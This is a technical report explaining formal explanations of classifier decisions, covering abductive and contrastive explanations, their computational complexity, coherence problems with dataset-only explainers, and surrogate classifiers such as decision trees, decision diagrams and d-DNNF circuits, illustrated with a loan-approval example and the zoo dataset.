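# Surrogate classifiers that match a model on a dataset and can be explained over the whole feature space

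## What it takes to explain one decision of a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into approved and refused. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and their inner workings are too complicated for anyone to see why they put a given input in a given class. A surrogate classifier is a simpler classifier that stands in for a complicated one. People explain the surrogate's decision and use that as an explanation of the original's.

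Someone who is refused a loan, a job or a visa may have a legal right to a reason, as Cooper and Amgoud note in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024). A reason that applies equally well to successful applicants is not much use. Formal explainability, the field that Marques-Silva surveys in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), therefore strictly requires an explanation to be a provable claim about the classifier.

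### Inputs, answers and a small example

In this report, κ is the classifier whose decisions need explaining, also called "the model". It takes n features, each with a finite list of possible values, so a quantity such as age must first be divided into bands. The feature space F is the set of all possible inputs, one for every combination of feature values. The model is a function that assigns a class to every input in F, including combinations that never occur in reality, such as a pregnant man.

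Suppose a bank's model takes three yes-or-no features of an applicant: a steady income (feature 1), savings (feature 2) and a guarantor (feature 3). It outputs 1, for approval, when the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two. Otherwise it outputs 0.

| Input | 1: income | 2: savings | 3: guarantor | κ | In dataset D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
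| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| g | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The eight rows make up the whole feature space. A dataset D is a finite set of inputs with the class the model assigns to each, and here it contains the m = 4 rows a, d, g and h. An analyst with black-box access can submit any input to the model and see the class it returns, but cannot see the rule the model uses. An analyst who has only D knows the model's class for those four inputs and cannot query the model on any others.

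### "Why?" and "why not?"

Take applicant h, who has everything and gets the loan. Call this input v = (1, 1, 1) and its class c = 1. A set X of features is a *weak abductive explanation* of the decision when

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

This means that whenever the features in X have the values they have in v, the class is c, whatever values the other features take. Since v is fixed, we can name just the features, so {1, 2} stands for "steady income and savings". That set qualifies because the model approves g and h, the only rows with both. The set {1, 3} also qualifies because the model approves f and h, the only rows with those two features. Income alone does not qualify because the model refuses row e, which has a steady income. The set {2, 3} does not qualify either, because the model refuses row d, which has both features.

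The full set {1, 2, 3} also passes the test, but only because it repeats the entire input. Every decision of every classifier has a weak abductive explanation of that kind. An *abductive explanation* is therefore defined as a weak abductive explanation that fails the test if any feature is dropped. Applicant h has two, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Other authors call abductive explanations prime implicant explanations or sufficient reasons.

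A weak abductive explanation remains one when a feature is added, because fewer inputs then match. Removing features one at a time is therefore enough to test whether an explanation is minimal. Marques-Silva considers this observation central to the field's algorithms. The simplest algorithm starts with all n features and checks each in order, discarding it if the remaining features are still a weak abductive explanation. This takes n checks, whatever the order. For applicant h, discarding income fails at row d, so income stays. Discarding savings works. Discarding the guarantor as well would leave only income, which fails at row e, so the guarantor stays and the result is {1, 3}. If the algorithm had tried the guarantor before savings, the result would have been {1, 2}.

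A person may care less about why the decision came out as it did than about what would have changed it. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation when

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features Y such that some change to the features in Y, with all others held fixed, changes the class. Applicant h has two. The first is {1}, because removing the income gives row d, a refusal. The second is {2, 3}, because removing both the savings and the guarantor gives row e, a refusal, while removing the savings alone gives row f and removing the guarantor alone gives row g, both approvals. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), point out that any such set also yields an adversarial example, an altered input that flips the prediction.

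Contrastive explanations tend to matter more to people who receive an unfavorable decision. Applicant a, who has no income, savings or guarantor, is refused. The contrastive explanations of the refusal are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, meaning that the applicant would be accepted with a steady income and either some savings or a guarantor. The abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

### How the two kinds fit together

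Both applicants have the same four sets as explanations, but the abductive explanations for one are the contrastive explanations for the other. For each applicant, either list determines the other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. For applicant h, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. Any set that hits both must contain 1 and at least one of 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are exactly the abductive explanations.

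This holds for every classifier. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derived it in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) from a theorem about diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s. There is also a short, direct argument.

Suppose a set of features X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. By the definition of Y, some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y but has a different class. Since X lies outside Y, x agrees with v on X, so agreeing with v on X does not guarantee v's class. A weak abductive explanation must therefore include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

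Now suppose X is not a weak abductive explanation. Then some input x agrees with v on X but has a different class. The features on which x and v differ form a weak contrastive explanation, and none of them is in X. Dropping features from that set until it is minimal gives a contrastive explanation that X does not hit. So the weak abductive explanations are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets.

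Conversely, contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. A feature therefore occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, so the same features matter for both kinds. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrastive explanations and computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a smallest abductive explanation directly, even though the hitting-set step is itself NP-hard.

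A complete list of explanations can be very long, though. For example, a model with 20 binary features might output 1 when at least ten of them are 1. For the input with all ones, any ten features form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 explanations. Most work therefore aims to find just one.

### Why one explanation can already be too expensive

Both kinds of explanation are easy to find when the classifier is given as a truth table. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites polynomial-time algorithms for this, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. But with n binary features the table has 2ⁿ rows, and nobody writes it out. People instead have a compact description of the classifier, such as a logical formula or the weights of a network, or only black-box access.

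Everything above relies on checking whether a set is a weak abductive explanation. For compact descriptions, this check is co-NP-complete in general, a result that *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) credits to *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021). The class co-NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof, which here is one input that matches the proposed explanation but gets another class. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because it is a claim about all matching inputs. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

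*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that checking weak abductive explanations is co-NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, the basic kind of neural network. The proof is a reduction from tautology checking, a standard co-NP-complete problem that asks whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of its variables. Any formula can be converted in polynomial time into a network that computes the same function. If the network outputs 0 on the all-zeros input, the formula is not a tautology. If it outputs 1, the empty set of features is a weak abductive explanation of that output exactly when the network outputs 1 on every input, which means the formula is a tautology. A fast checker for explanations would therefore give a fast checker for tautologies.

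How much this worst case matters in practice is debatable. Finding one abductive explanation takes only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. Marques-Silva objects to equating "computationally hard" with "hopeless", since modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. His objection has held up well for some kinds of classifier. For example, he cites work in which formal explanations of random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. It has held up less well for neural networks. Amgoud and colleagues wrote in 2024 that formally correct methods had succeeded only on relatively small networks.

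An abductive explanation is minimal in that no feature can be removed from it, but a quite different set of features might be smaller. Finding a smallest explanation is harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for a neural network, deciding whether a sufficient set within a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. That class is one level above NP and co-NP, since a solver has to guess a set and then also do the co-NP check that the set is sufficient.

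Accepting a probabilistic explanation instead of a strict one does not reliably make the computation easier either. Such an explanation is a set of features that, when fixed, yields the class with, say, 95 per cent probability while the others vary at random. Izza, Huang and colleagues, in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), report that for classifiers represented as Boolean circuits, the resulting decision problem is complete for NP^PP, a class they expect to remain beyond automated reasoners. They find practical methods for simpler classifiers such as decision trees, though. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimal probabilistic contrastive explanations for neural networks or tree ensembles, even when the probabilities come from a finite dataset.

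With black-box access, an analyst has no formula to give a solver and can only query the classifier. Suppose the analyst wants to confirm that a set X guarantees the class, and k binary features remain free. There are 2ᵏ ways to fill them in, and confirming the explanation requires querying all of them, because the last could differ even if every other answer agreed. With 30 free features, that means 1,073,741,824 queries, or about twelve days at a thousand per second. With 40, it means about 35 years. Refuting a false explanation may be much quicker, since one exception is enough, but the analyst does not know beforehand whether the explanation is false.

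The best-known explanation tools avoid this work by looking at only some of the inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. LIME samples inputs near the one in question and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the classifier's outputs there. Anchors uses samples to find a set of features that appears to determine the class. Both need only black-box access, and both can be wrong because the sample may miss an exception. In the loan example, a sample of rows a, d, g and h is consistent with "steady income, therefore approved", but row e is a counterexample. Izza and colleagues describe the result, an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one. This violates coherence, the requirement that explanations for two different classes never both apply to one input.

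Amgoud and colleagues proposed explaining a different kind of stand-in, a surrogate classifier σ that agrees with the model κ on every row of a dataset. The surrogate belongs to a family of classifiers whose decisions can be explained over the whole feature space in polynomial time.

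## Why explanations drawn from data alone conflict, and how a surrogate removes the conflict

An analyst who has only a dataset could do without a surrogate and check explanations against the rows alone. Cooper and Amgoud worked out this option, which is the cheapest one available. Take a dataset D with m rows and n features, and let v be one of the rows. A set X of features is a *dataset-based weak abductive explanation* of v's class when

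for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The definition is the same as before, except that x ranges over the rows of D instead of the whole feature space F. A *dataset-based abductive explanation* is a set of features that passes this test but fails it if any feature is removed.

### What checking against the rows costs

Testing a set takes at most n comparisons in each of m rows, so it runs in O(mn) time. The deletion algorithm, which discards features one at a time, runs this test n times and so finds a dataset-based abductive explanation in O(mn²) time. The model's complexity does not affect this running time, because the test uses only the model's recorded predictions.

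*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) cut the time for finding one explanation to O(mn). For every row whose class differs from v's, the algorithm lists the features on which that row differs from v. A set of features is a dataset-based weak abductive explanation exactly when it includes at least one feature from each list. The algorithm starts with all the features and keeps a counter for each list of how many of its features are still in the set. Discarding a feature lowers the counter of every list that contains it. If a counter reaches zero, the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counters. Each feature needs at most two passes over the rows, so the total time is O(mn).

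Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that finding a smallest dataset-based abductive explanation is NP-hard even with so little to check, because the task amounts to choosing as few features as possible so that every list contains at least one of them. The number of explanations can also be exponential in the number of features. If the lists are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on, each explanation contains one feature from every pair, so n features give 2ⁿᐟ² explanations.

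In practice the method handles large tables. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran it on 30 real-world datasets with between 1,000 and more than a million rows, and between 10 and 250 features. The slow step was listing all the dataset-based contrastive explanations, the minimal changes that turn v into a row with a different class. This took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on the slowest. With that list available, finding one abductive explanation took at most 71.3 seconds.

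### Explanations that fit the rows and contradict each other

In the loan example, the dataset contains two refused applicants, a and d, and two approved ones, g and h. Applicant d differs from h only in having no income, so every explanation of h's approval must include income. Income alone is also enough, since neither a nor d has any. The only dataset-based abductive explanation of h's approval is therefore "steady income".

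Applicant a has none of the features. Both approved applicants in the dataset have a steady income and savings, so "no steady income" and "no savings" each explain a's refusal. If the deletion algorithm tries the features in numerical order, it discards income first and ends with "no savings". The analyst now has two rules: applicants with a steady income get the loan, and applicants without savings do not. Both rules apply to applicants e and f, who have a steady income and no savings. The model refuses e and approves f, so the first rule is wrong about e and the second is wrong about f.

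Contrastive explanations do not have this problem. Row d proves that h would be refused without an income, because d records an actual output of the model. A larger dataset might show that a smaller change is enough to change the decision for some applicant, but it could not make the original claim false. A dataset-based abductive explanation is a claim about every matching input, but the dataset contains only some of them. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call contrastive explanations pessimistic and abductive ones optimistic.

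In this case the analyst could have avoided the conflict by choosing "no steady income" for applicant a. For some datasets, no choice of explanations avoids it. Amgoud and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, three classes and three rows: (0, 1) with class 0, (1, 0) with class 1, and (0, 0) with class 2.

For the row (0, 1), "feature 2 = 1" is a sufficient explanation because no other row has that value. "Feature 1 = 0" is not, because (0, 0) also has it and belongs to another class. So the only dataset-based abductive explanation of this row is "feature 2 = 1". By the same reasoning, the only one for (1, 0) is "feature 1 = 1". Both explanations apply to the input (1, 1), which is missing from the dataset. They imply different classes for it, but the model assigns it only one, so at least one explanation is false, and both are false if that class is 2.

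### Why no explainer can have every desirable property

An *explainer* is a procedure that takes a classifier, a dataset and one row of that dataset, and returns a set of explanations. Amgoud and colleagues study explainers through axioms, which are properties every explainer would ideally have. Several of these come from *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022), which stated them for explanations of whole classes rather than single decisions. Five of the axioms are relevant here.

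| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation of a row uses only values that the row has. |
| Validity | No row of D with a different class matches the explanation. |
| Success | Every row gets at least one explanation. |
| Coherence | Explanations of rows with different classes never both apply to one input, whether or not that input is in D. |
| Irreducibility | If an explanation loses any feature, some row of D with a different class matches what is left. |

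Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer satisfies feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility on every dataset. They first show that feasibility, success and coherence imply validity. Suppose an explanation E of one row also matched a row y with a different class. Success guarantees that y has its own explanation E′, and feasibility guarantees that E′ matches y. Then E and E′ both match y, which coherence forbids.

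Suppose an explainer has all four properties and is given the three-row dataset. For the row (0, 1), feasibility and validity leave two candidates: "feature 2 = 1" and the full row. Irreducibility excludes the full row because the value of feature 1 is unnecessary there. Success requires the explainer to return something, so it returns "feature 2 = 1". For (1, 0), it must likewise return "feature 1 = 1". Both explanations apply to (1, 1), so the explainer violates coherence.

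The result does not depend on having three classes. Suppose the analyst in the loan example had received rows c, e, f and g instead. Applicant c has only savings and is refused. Applicant g is approved and differs from c only in having an income, so the one minimal explanation for c is "no steady income". Applicant f has an income and a guarantor and is approved. Applicant e is refused and differs from f only in lacking the guarantor, so the one minimal explanation for f is "has a guarantor". Both explanations apply to b and d, who have a guarantor and no income, yet one explains a refusal and the other an approval.

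Anyone who designs an explainer therefore has to give up at least one desirable property. Explainers that return the dataset-based abductive explanations keep success and irreducibility but lose coherence. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier had already proved in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023) that success and coherence conflict when explanations must be minimal. Some of the explainers they built keep coherence and give up success.

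These explainers treat each minimal explanation, together with its class, as an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and can apply to the same input. The explainer finds sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. In an example with seven rows, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier find eight arguments and nine such sets. The best three sets explain six rows each, so every set leaves at least one row without an explanation.

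Amgoud and colleagues prefer to give up irreducibility. Laws that grant a right to an explanation make it hard to leave anyone without one, and coherence protects people from contradictory reasons. Accepting some unnecessary features seems a smaller loss. Another argument for their choice is that the model's true explanations can also violate irreducibility. Over the whole feature space, "steady income and savings" is an abductive explanation of applicant h's approval. In the dataset of a, d, g and h, however, the savings look unnecessary because no refused row has a steady income. An explainer that enforced irreducibility on this dataset would have to reject a correct explanation.

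### Three explainers that keep coherence

Without irreducibility, the other properties are compatible. Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer satisfies feasibility, success and coherence if and only if it draws its explanations from what they call an *envelope*. An envelope is a collection of dataset-based weak abductive explanations that contains at least one for every row and in which explanations for different classes never apply to the same input. For each row, the explainer returns the members of the envelope that match that row. They describe three tractable explainers of this type.

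The *trivial explainer* returns the whole row as the explanation. Applicant h's explanation would be that the bank approved the loan because h has a steady income, savings and a guarantor. Coherence holds because no input can match two different rows, but the applicant learns nothing.

The *irrefutable explainer* returns every dataset-based weak abductive explanation that conflicts with no other. For applicant h, it returns "steady income and savings" but not "steady income". The latter conflicts with "no savings", a dataset-based explanation of a's refusal, because both apply to e and f. The explainer always returns at least one explanation, since the full row conflicts with no other explanation.

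A row can have exponentially many explanations, but Amgoud and colleagues show that checking one candidate per row is enough to detect a conflict. Suppose E is an explanation of row x, and x′ is a row with a different class. The candidate is the set of all values of x′ except those that contradict E. If this set is a dataset-based weak abductive explanation of x′, it conflicts with E. If it is not, no subset of it is one either, so no explanation of x′ conflicts with E. The check takes O(mn) time for each of at most m rows, or O(m²n) in total. The deletion algorithm can then shrink the explanation with n such checks.

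The irrefutable explainer is so cautious that it can discard true explanations because they conflict with false ones. For example, the model approves every applicant with a steady income and a guarantor, but the explainer rejects this explanation of h's approval because it conflicts at applicant f with the false explanation "no savings". Despite this caution, the explanations it keeps can still be false. If the dataset consists of (0, 0) with class 0 and (1, 0) with class 1, then "feature 1 = 0" is an irrefutable explanation of class 0, although the model may well put (0, 1) in class 1.

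### The surrogate explainer

The *surrogate explainer* avoids conflicts by using the same classifier σ for every row. This classifier is defined on the whole feature space and satisfies σ(y) = κ(y) for every row y of D. For a row v, the explainer returns every set X of features that is a weak abductive explanation of σ(v) over the whole feature space. A suitable σ always exists because, for any dataset, there is a decision tree that matches it. A tree's decisions can also be explained in polynomial time.

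Feasibility follows directly from the definition because X refers only to values of v, and success follows because the full set of features always qualifies. The other two properties have short proofs.

*Validity.* Let X explain row v, and let z be any row of D that matches v on X. Since z also belongs to F, σ(z) = σ(v). The surrogate and the model agree on D, so κ(z) = κ(v).

Explanations from the surrogate σ are *coherent*, meaning that no input can match explanations for two different classes. Let X explain row v and X′ explain row w, where κ(v) ≠ κ(w). Suppose some input z in F matches v on X and w on X′. Then σ(z) = σ(v) = κ(v) and σ(z) = σ(w) = κ(w), which is impossible because σ gives z only one class.

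The proof of coherence works for any function on the whole feature space, even one that imitates the model poorly outside the dataset. Amgoud and Ben-Naim had already proved that sufficient reasons are coherent when they hold over every possible input. A surrogate lets someone who has only a dataset use that result.

In the three-row dataset, the conflict arose because nothing determined the class of (1, 1). A surrogate has to give that input a class, and its choice determines the explanations:

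| σ(1, 1) | Abductive explanation of (0, 1) | Abductive explanation of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 2 = 1 | feature 1 = 1 and feature 2 = 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 = 0 and feature 2 = 1 | feature 1 = 1 |
| 2 | feature 1 = 0 and feature 2 = 1 | feature 1 = 1 and feature 2 = 0 |

All three surrogates match the dataset perfectly, and each gives coherent explanations. In the first two, one of the original short explanations stays the same and the other gains a feature, while in the third, both explanations gain a feature.

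Amgoud and colleagues also prove a converse, that any envelope comes from some surrogate. Given an envelope, let σ assign each input the class supported by the explanations it matches, or an arbitrary class if it matches none. No input gets two classes, because explanations in an envelope that support different classes cannot both apply. Every row of D matches at least one explanation, so σ agrees with the model on D. By construction, every explanation in the envelope also holds for σ over the whole feature space.

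This σ can be a decision list, which is a sequence of rules of the form "if the input matches E, output class c; otherwise go to the next rule", with a default class at the end. One explanation per row covers the dataset, so the list needs at most m rules. For example, the second surrogate in the table is the list "if feature 1 = 1, output 1; otherwise, if feature 2 = 1, output 0; otherwise, output 2".

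Because the converse also holds, choosing a coherent set of explanations for a dataset is closely related to choosing a surrogate. Even the trivial and irrefutable explainers have surrogates that justify everything they return. But a surrogate obtained this way may be hard to explain. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that finding an abductive explanation for a decision list is computationally hard in general. The explanations already in the envelope require no further computation, but reducing them to minimal ones may require a lot. Amgoud and colleagues note that the list can be rewritten as a decision tree, which is easy to explain but may be much larger.

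### Antelopes and crows

Amgoud and colleagues compare the explainers on the zoo dataset, a standard collection of 101 animals with 16 features each. The animals fall into seven classes: mammal, bird, reptile, fish, amphibian, bug and invertebrate. The researchers assume a model that classifies all 101 correctly.

Explanations checked only against the dataset's rows are very short. The antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and every animal in the dataset that gives milk is a mammal. The crow is a bird because it has feathers, and only birds in the dataset have feathers. These two explanations conflict because the feature space includes an animal that has feathers and gives milk, which would have to be both a bird and a mammal.

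This matters even though no animal in the dataset has both, because the analyst cannot tell in general which combinations of features will turn up. Cooper and Amgoud imagine an explainer that gives milking its young as the reason a mouse is a mammal, and laying eggs as the reason an eagle is not. The platypus does both, so the two explanations conflict. In the loan example, the explanations conflicted on ordinary applicants.

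The irrefutable explainer removes the conflict, but it needs 14 of the 16 features to explain why the antelope is a mammal: it has hair, has no feathers, lays no eggs, gives milk, does not fly, is not aquatic, is not a predator, has teeth, has a backbone, breathes, is not venomous, has four legs, has a tail and is cat-sized. This explanation is minimal in the sense that dropping any one of these features makes it refutable, but it is hardly more useful than a full description of the animal.

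Amgoud and colleagues built the surrogate with ID3, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by repeatedly picking the feature that best separates the classes. The resulting tree classifies all 101 animals correctly. Its first test is whether the animal gives milk, which separates the mammals from everything else. The tree's only abductive explanation for the antelope is "gives milk". For the crow, the explanation is "gives no milk and has feathers", so the two explanations can no longer apply to the same animal.

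The crow's explanation has an extra condition because the tree tests for milk before feathers and classifies any animal that gives milk as a mammal, even if it has feathers. A tree that tested for feathers first could match the dataset equally well, since every feathered animal in the dataset is a bird. That tree would explain the crow by "has feathers" and the antelope by "has no feathers and gives milk".

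### What the surrogate assumes

Amgoud and colleagues concede this point, calling the surrogate "essentially an arbitrary choice". The zoo dataset has 16 features with at least two values each, so its feature space contains at least 65,536 inputs. The dataset fixes the class of at most 101 of them, and the surrogate assigns classes to the rest. Its explanations are guaranteed to hold for σ over the whole feature space, but they are guaranteed to hold for the model only on the rows of D.

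In the loan example, too, ID3 trained on rows a, d, g and h would produce a tree that tests only for a steady income, because that feature separates the two classes perfectly. The tree's explanations are coherent, but its explanation for applicant h is that a steady income was enough, and applicant e is still a counterexample to that.

A surrogate can also hide explanations that are true. An explanation that guarantees a class over the whole feature space also guarantees it on the rows of D, so the full list of dataset-based weak abductive explanations always contains the true ones, mixed with false ones. A surrogate keeps a coherent selection from that list, but it may drop true explanations and keep false ones. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no features and a dataset of seven of the 16 possible inputs. A standard tree-building program produced a tree that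 tests only feature 1, so the tree's explanation for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) is {1}. The seven rows alone give two minimal explanations, {1} and {2, 4}. Over all 16 inputs, {1} is false and {2, 4} is true.

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, criticize the existing coherent explainers for such assumptions about unknown inputs, for their computing time and for the size of their explanations. They note that only the trivial explainer, of the three, is monotonic, meaning that its explanations remain valid when the dataset grows. They propose consensus-based explanations to obtain this property with fewer features.

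## Choosing a family that can fit any dataset: trees, decision diagrams and circuits

The family from which a surrogate is chosen must contain a classifier that agrees with the model on every row of the dataset, and every classifier in it must be explainable over the whole feature space in polynomial time. Decision lists and majority votes among decision trees can fit any dataset, but explaining their decisions is hard in general. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that finding one abductive explanation of such a vote is co-NP-hard even if no tree exceeds a fixed size.

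Single decision trees, decision diagrams and a type of logical circuit called d-DNNF meet both demands. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each on one feature, that ends in leaves labelled with classes. Any two rows of a dataset differ in some feature, so another test can always separate them. Amgoud and colleagues note that m − 1 tests are enough to give each of m rows its own leaf, which then takes the class the model gave that row. Tree-fitting programs usually need fewer tests, because rows of the same class can share a leaf. Any tree can be rewritten as a decision diagram or a d-DNNF circuit, so these can fit any dataset too.

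### One algorithm and one test

The deletion algorithm works in all three families. Let v be the input and c = σ(v) the class the surrogate gives it. The algorithm starts with all n features and checks them one at a time, dropping a feature if the values of v on the other remaining features still guarantee class c. One pass is enough, because a feature that can't be dropped at one step can't be dropped later, when fewer features remain.

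The algorithm can also start from any smaller set of features that already guarantees the class. A similar algorithm finds a contrastive explanation by starting with all features free to change and fixing them one at a time to their values in v. If fixing a feature means the class can no longer change, the algorithm frees that feature again.

Marques-Silva describes both versions as one procedure, because both rely on the same test of whether the given values guarantee the class. Only this test depends on the family. Finding an explanation needs at most n tests, so it takes polynomial time if the test does.

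### Trees: looking for a leaf of another class

Take a surrogate that matches the bank's model on all eight inputs:

- No steady income: refuse.
- Steady income: check savings.
  - Savings: approve.
  - No savings: check for a guarantor.
    - Guarantor: approve.
    - No guarantor: refuse.

To check whether a set of features guarantees class c, start at the top of the tree. At each test, follow only the branch that matches v if the feature is in the set, and follow every branch if it isn't. The set guarantees c exactly when every leaf reached has class c. The check takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

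Applicant f has a steady income and a guarantor but no savings, and the tree approves the loan. Without income in the set, the search reaches the first refusal, so income stays. Without savings, the search follows both branches of the savings test, and both end in approval, so savings are dropped. With the guarantor removed as well, only income is left and the search reaches the last refusal, so the guarantor stays. The explanation is "steady income and a guarantor".

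Computing one explanation takes O(n) searches of the tree. If the features are yes-or-no and the tree has at most m − 1 tests, the total time is O(mn). The same algorithm takes O(mn²) when it checks explanations only against the rows of the dataset, so ensuring coherence adds no time once the tree is built.

Another way to do the same calculation is to list, for each leaf of another class, the features on which v contradicts the path to that leaf. A set of features guarantees the class exactly when it includes at least one feature from every list, because no leaf of another class can then be reached. For applicant f, the lists for the two refusals are {1} and {3}, where 1 is income and 3 is the guarantor.

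The contrastive explanations are exactly these lists, after discarding any list that contains another. This is because reaching a leaf requires changing every feature on its list, and changing those features is enough. An input therefore never has more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves of other classes. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove that all of them can be found in polynomial time.

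### Why the path through a tree is not a good explanation

People often explain a tree's decision by reading off the path from the top to the leaf. For applicant f, that gives "approved because of a steady income, no savings and a guarantor". This is a weak abductive explanation, since every input with those values reaches the same leaf. But it suggests that having no savings helped, when savings made no difference.

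Every tree for the loan model has a path with a redundant feature, whatever the order of its tests. In a tree with no redundant features, each path to an approval would be an abductive explanation. The only abductive explanations for approval are "income and savings" and "income and a guarantor". The tree would need a path for each, because applicant g matches only the first and applicant f only the second. But applicant h matches both, so h would have to follow both paths, which is impossible because an input can reach only one leaf.

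The redundancy can be much worse. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who fails at least one of 20 checks. In any tree, the path for an applicant who passes them all must include all 20 checks, since a failure on any one would change the result. If another applicant fails only the last check on that path, their path to refusal contains 19 passes and one failure, although the failure alone explains the refusal.

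Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that even trees of the smallest possible size can have arbitrarily many redundant features on a path. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundant features. They also found such features on paths in trees from several learning programs, trees printed in textbooks and provably optimal trees. They warn that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

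This problem comes from reading paths, not from using trees as surrogates. The path is still a good starting point for the deletion algorithm, which then only has to test the features on it. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) shows how to check in polynomial time whether a path is redundant.

### Decision diagrams: looking for a path to another class

A decision diagram works like a tree, except that branches can rejoin. Two different series of answers can lead to the same test if everything that follows is the same. In an *ordered* diagram, every path tests the features in the same order. In a *free* diagram, the order can vary between paths, but no path tests the same feature twice.

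The model in the earlier example outputs 1 when at least ten of its 20 yes-or-no features are 1. A diagram for it only has to track how many ones and zeros have come up so far. It can stop at ten ones or eleven zeros, so it needs 110 tests, one for each combination of zero to nine ones and zero to ten zeros.

As in a tree, the search follows the matching branch at each fixed feature and every branch at each free one, and the set fails if the search reaches another class. Branches in a diagram can merge, so the search should mark the tests it has visited to avoid repeating them. It then takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, even when the number of paths is exponential. In the example, fixing ten features leaves 1,024 ways to fill in the others, but the search visits at most 110 tests.

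Huang and colleagues prove that this works for a broad class of graphs that includes trees, ordered diagrams and diagrams with many-valued features. A path may test a feature more than once, as long as some input can follow it. Without that condition, the search could follow a path that requires an applicant to be both under 30 and over 40, and so reject a correct explanation.

They also warn about converting many-valued features into yes-or-no ones. If three yes-or-no features represent three age bands, an explanation must fix or free all three together. Otherwise it may cover applicants who belong to two age bands or to none.

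### Circuits: fixing values and counting

A d-DNNF is a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are yes-or-no features or their negations. The name stands for "deterministic decomposable negation normal form", and it refers to two conditions:

- *Decomposable*: the inputs of an AND gate have no features in common.
- *Deterministic*: no two inputs of an OR gate can be true at once.

The loan model is the circuit

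x₁ AND (x₂ OR (¬x₂ AND x₃)).

The OR gate is deterministic because one side is true only for applicants with savings and the other only for applicants without savings. The simpler formula x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) describes the same model but is not a d-DNNF, because an applicant can have both savings and a guarantor, which makes both sides of the OR true.

The two conditions make it easy to count the inputs for which the circuit outputs 1. To find the share of such inputs, we give each feature and each negation the value ½, then multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates. Multiplying is correct because the inputs of an AND gate depend on different features, and adding is correct because no two inputs of an OR gate are 1 at the same time. With k free features, multiplying the share by 2ᵏ gives the count.

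Testing a set of features means replacing them with their values in v and then counting. The set guarantees class 1 if the share is 1, and class 0 if the share is 0. For applicant h, fixing only the income leaves x₂ OR (¬x₂ AND x₃), with a share of ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾, so income alone is not enough. Fixing the guarantor too raises the share to ½ + ½ · 1 = 1, so "steady income and a guarantor" guarantees approval. Each count takes one pass through the circuit.

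The test does not require full counting. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) prove in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* that one abductive and one contrastive explanation can be found in polynomial time for any family that allows three operations in polynomial time: fixing values, checking whether the output can be 1, and checking whether it is always 1.

A circuit has only two possible outputs, so a problem with more than two classes needs one circuit per class. Exactly one of these circuits must output 1 on each input. Fixing the values of a set of features then guarantees a class if no other class's circuit can output 1. This check does not require the OR gates to be deterministic, so the circuits can be more compact.

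### Which questions stay hard

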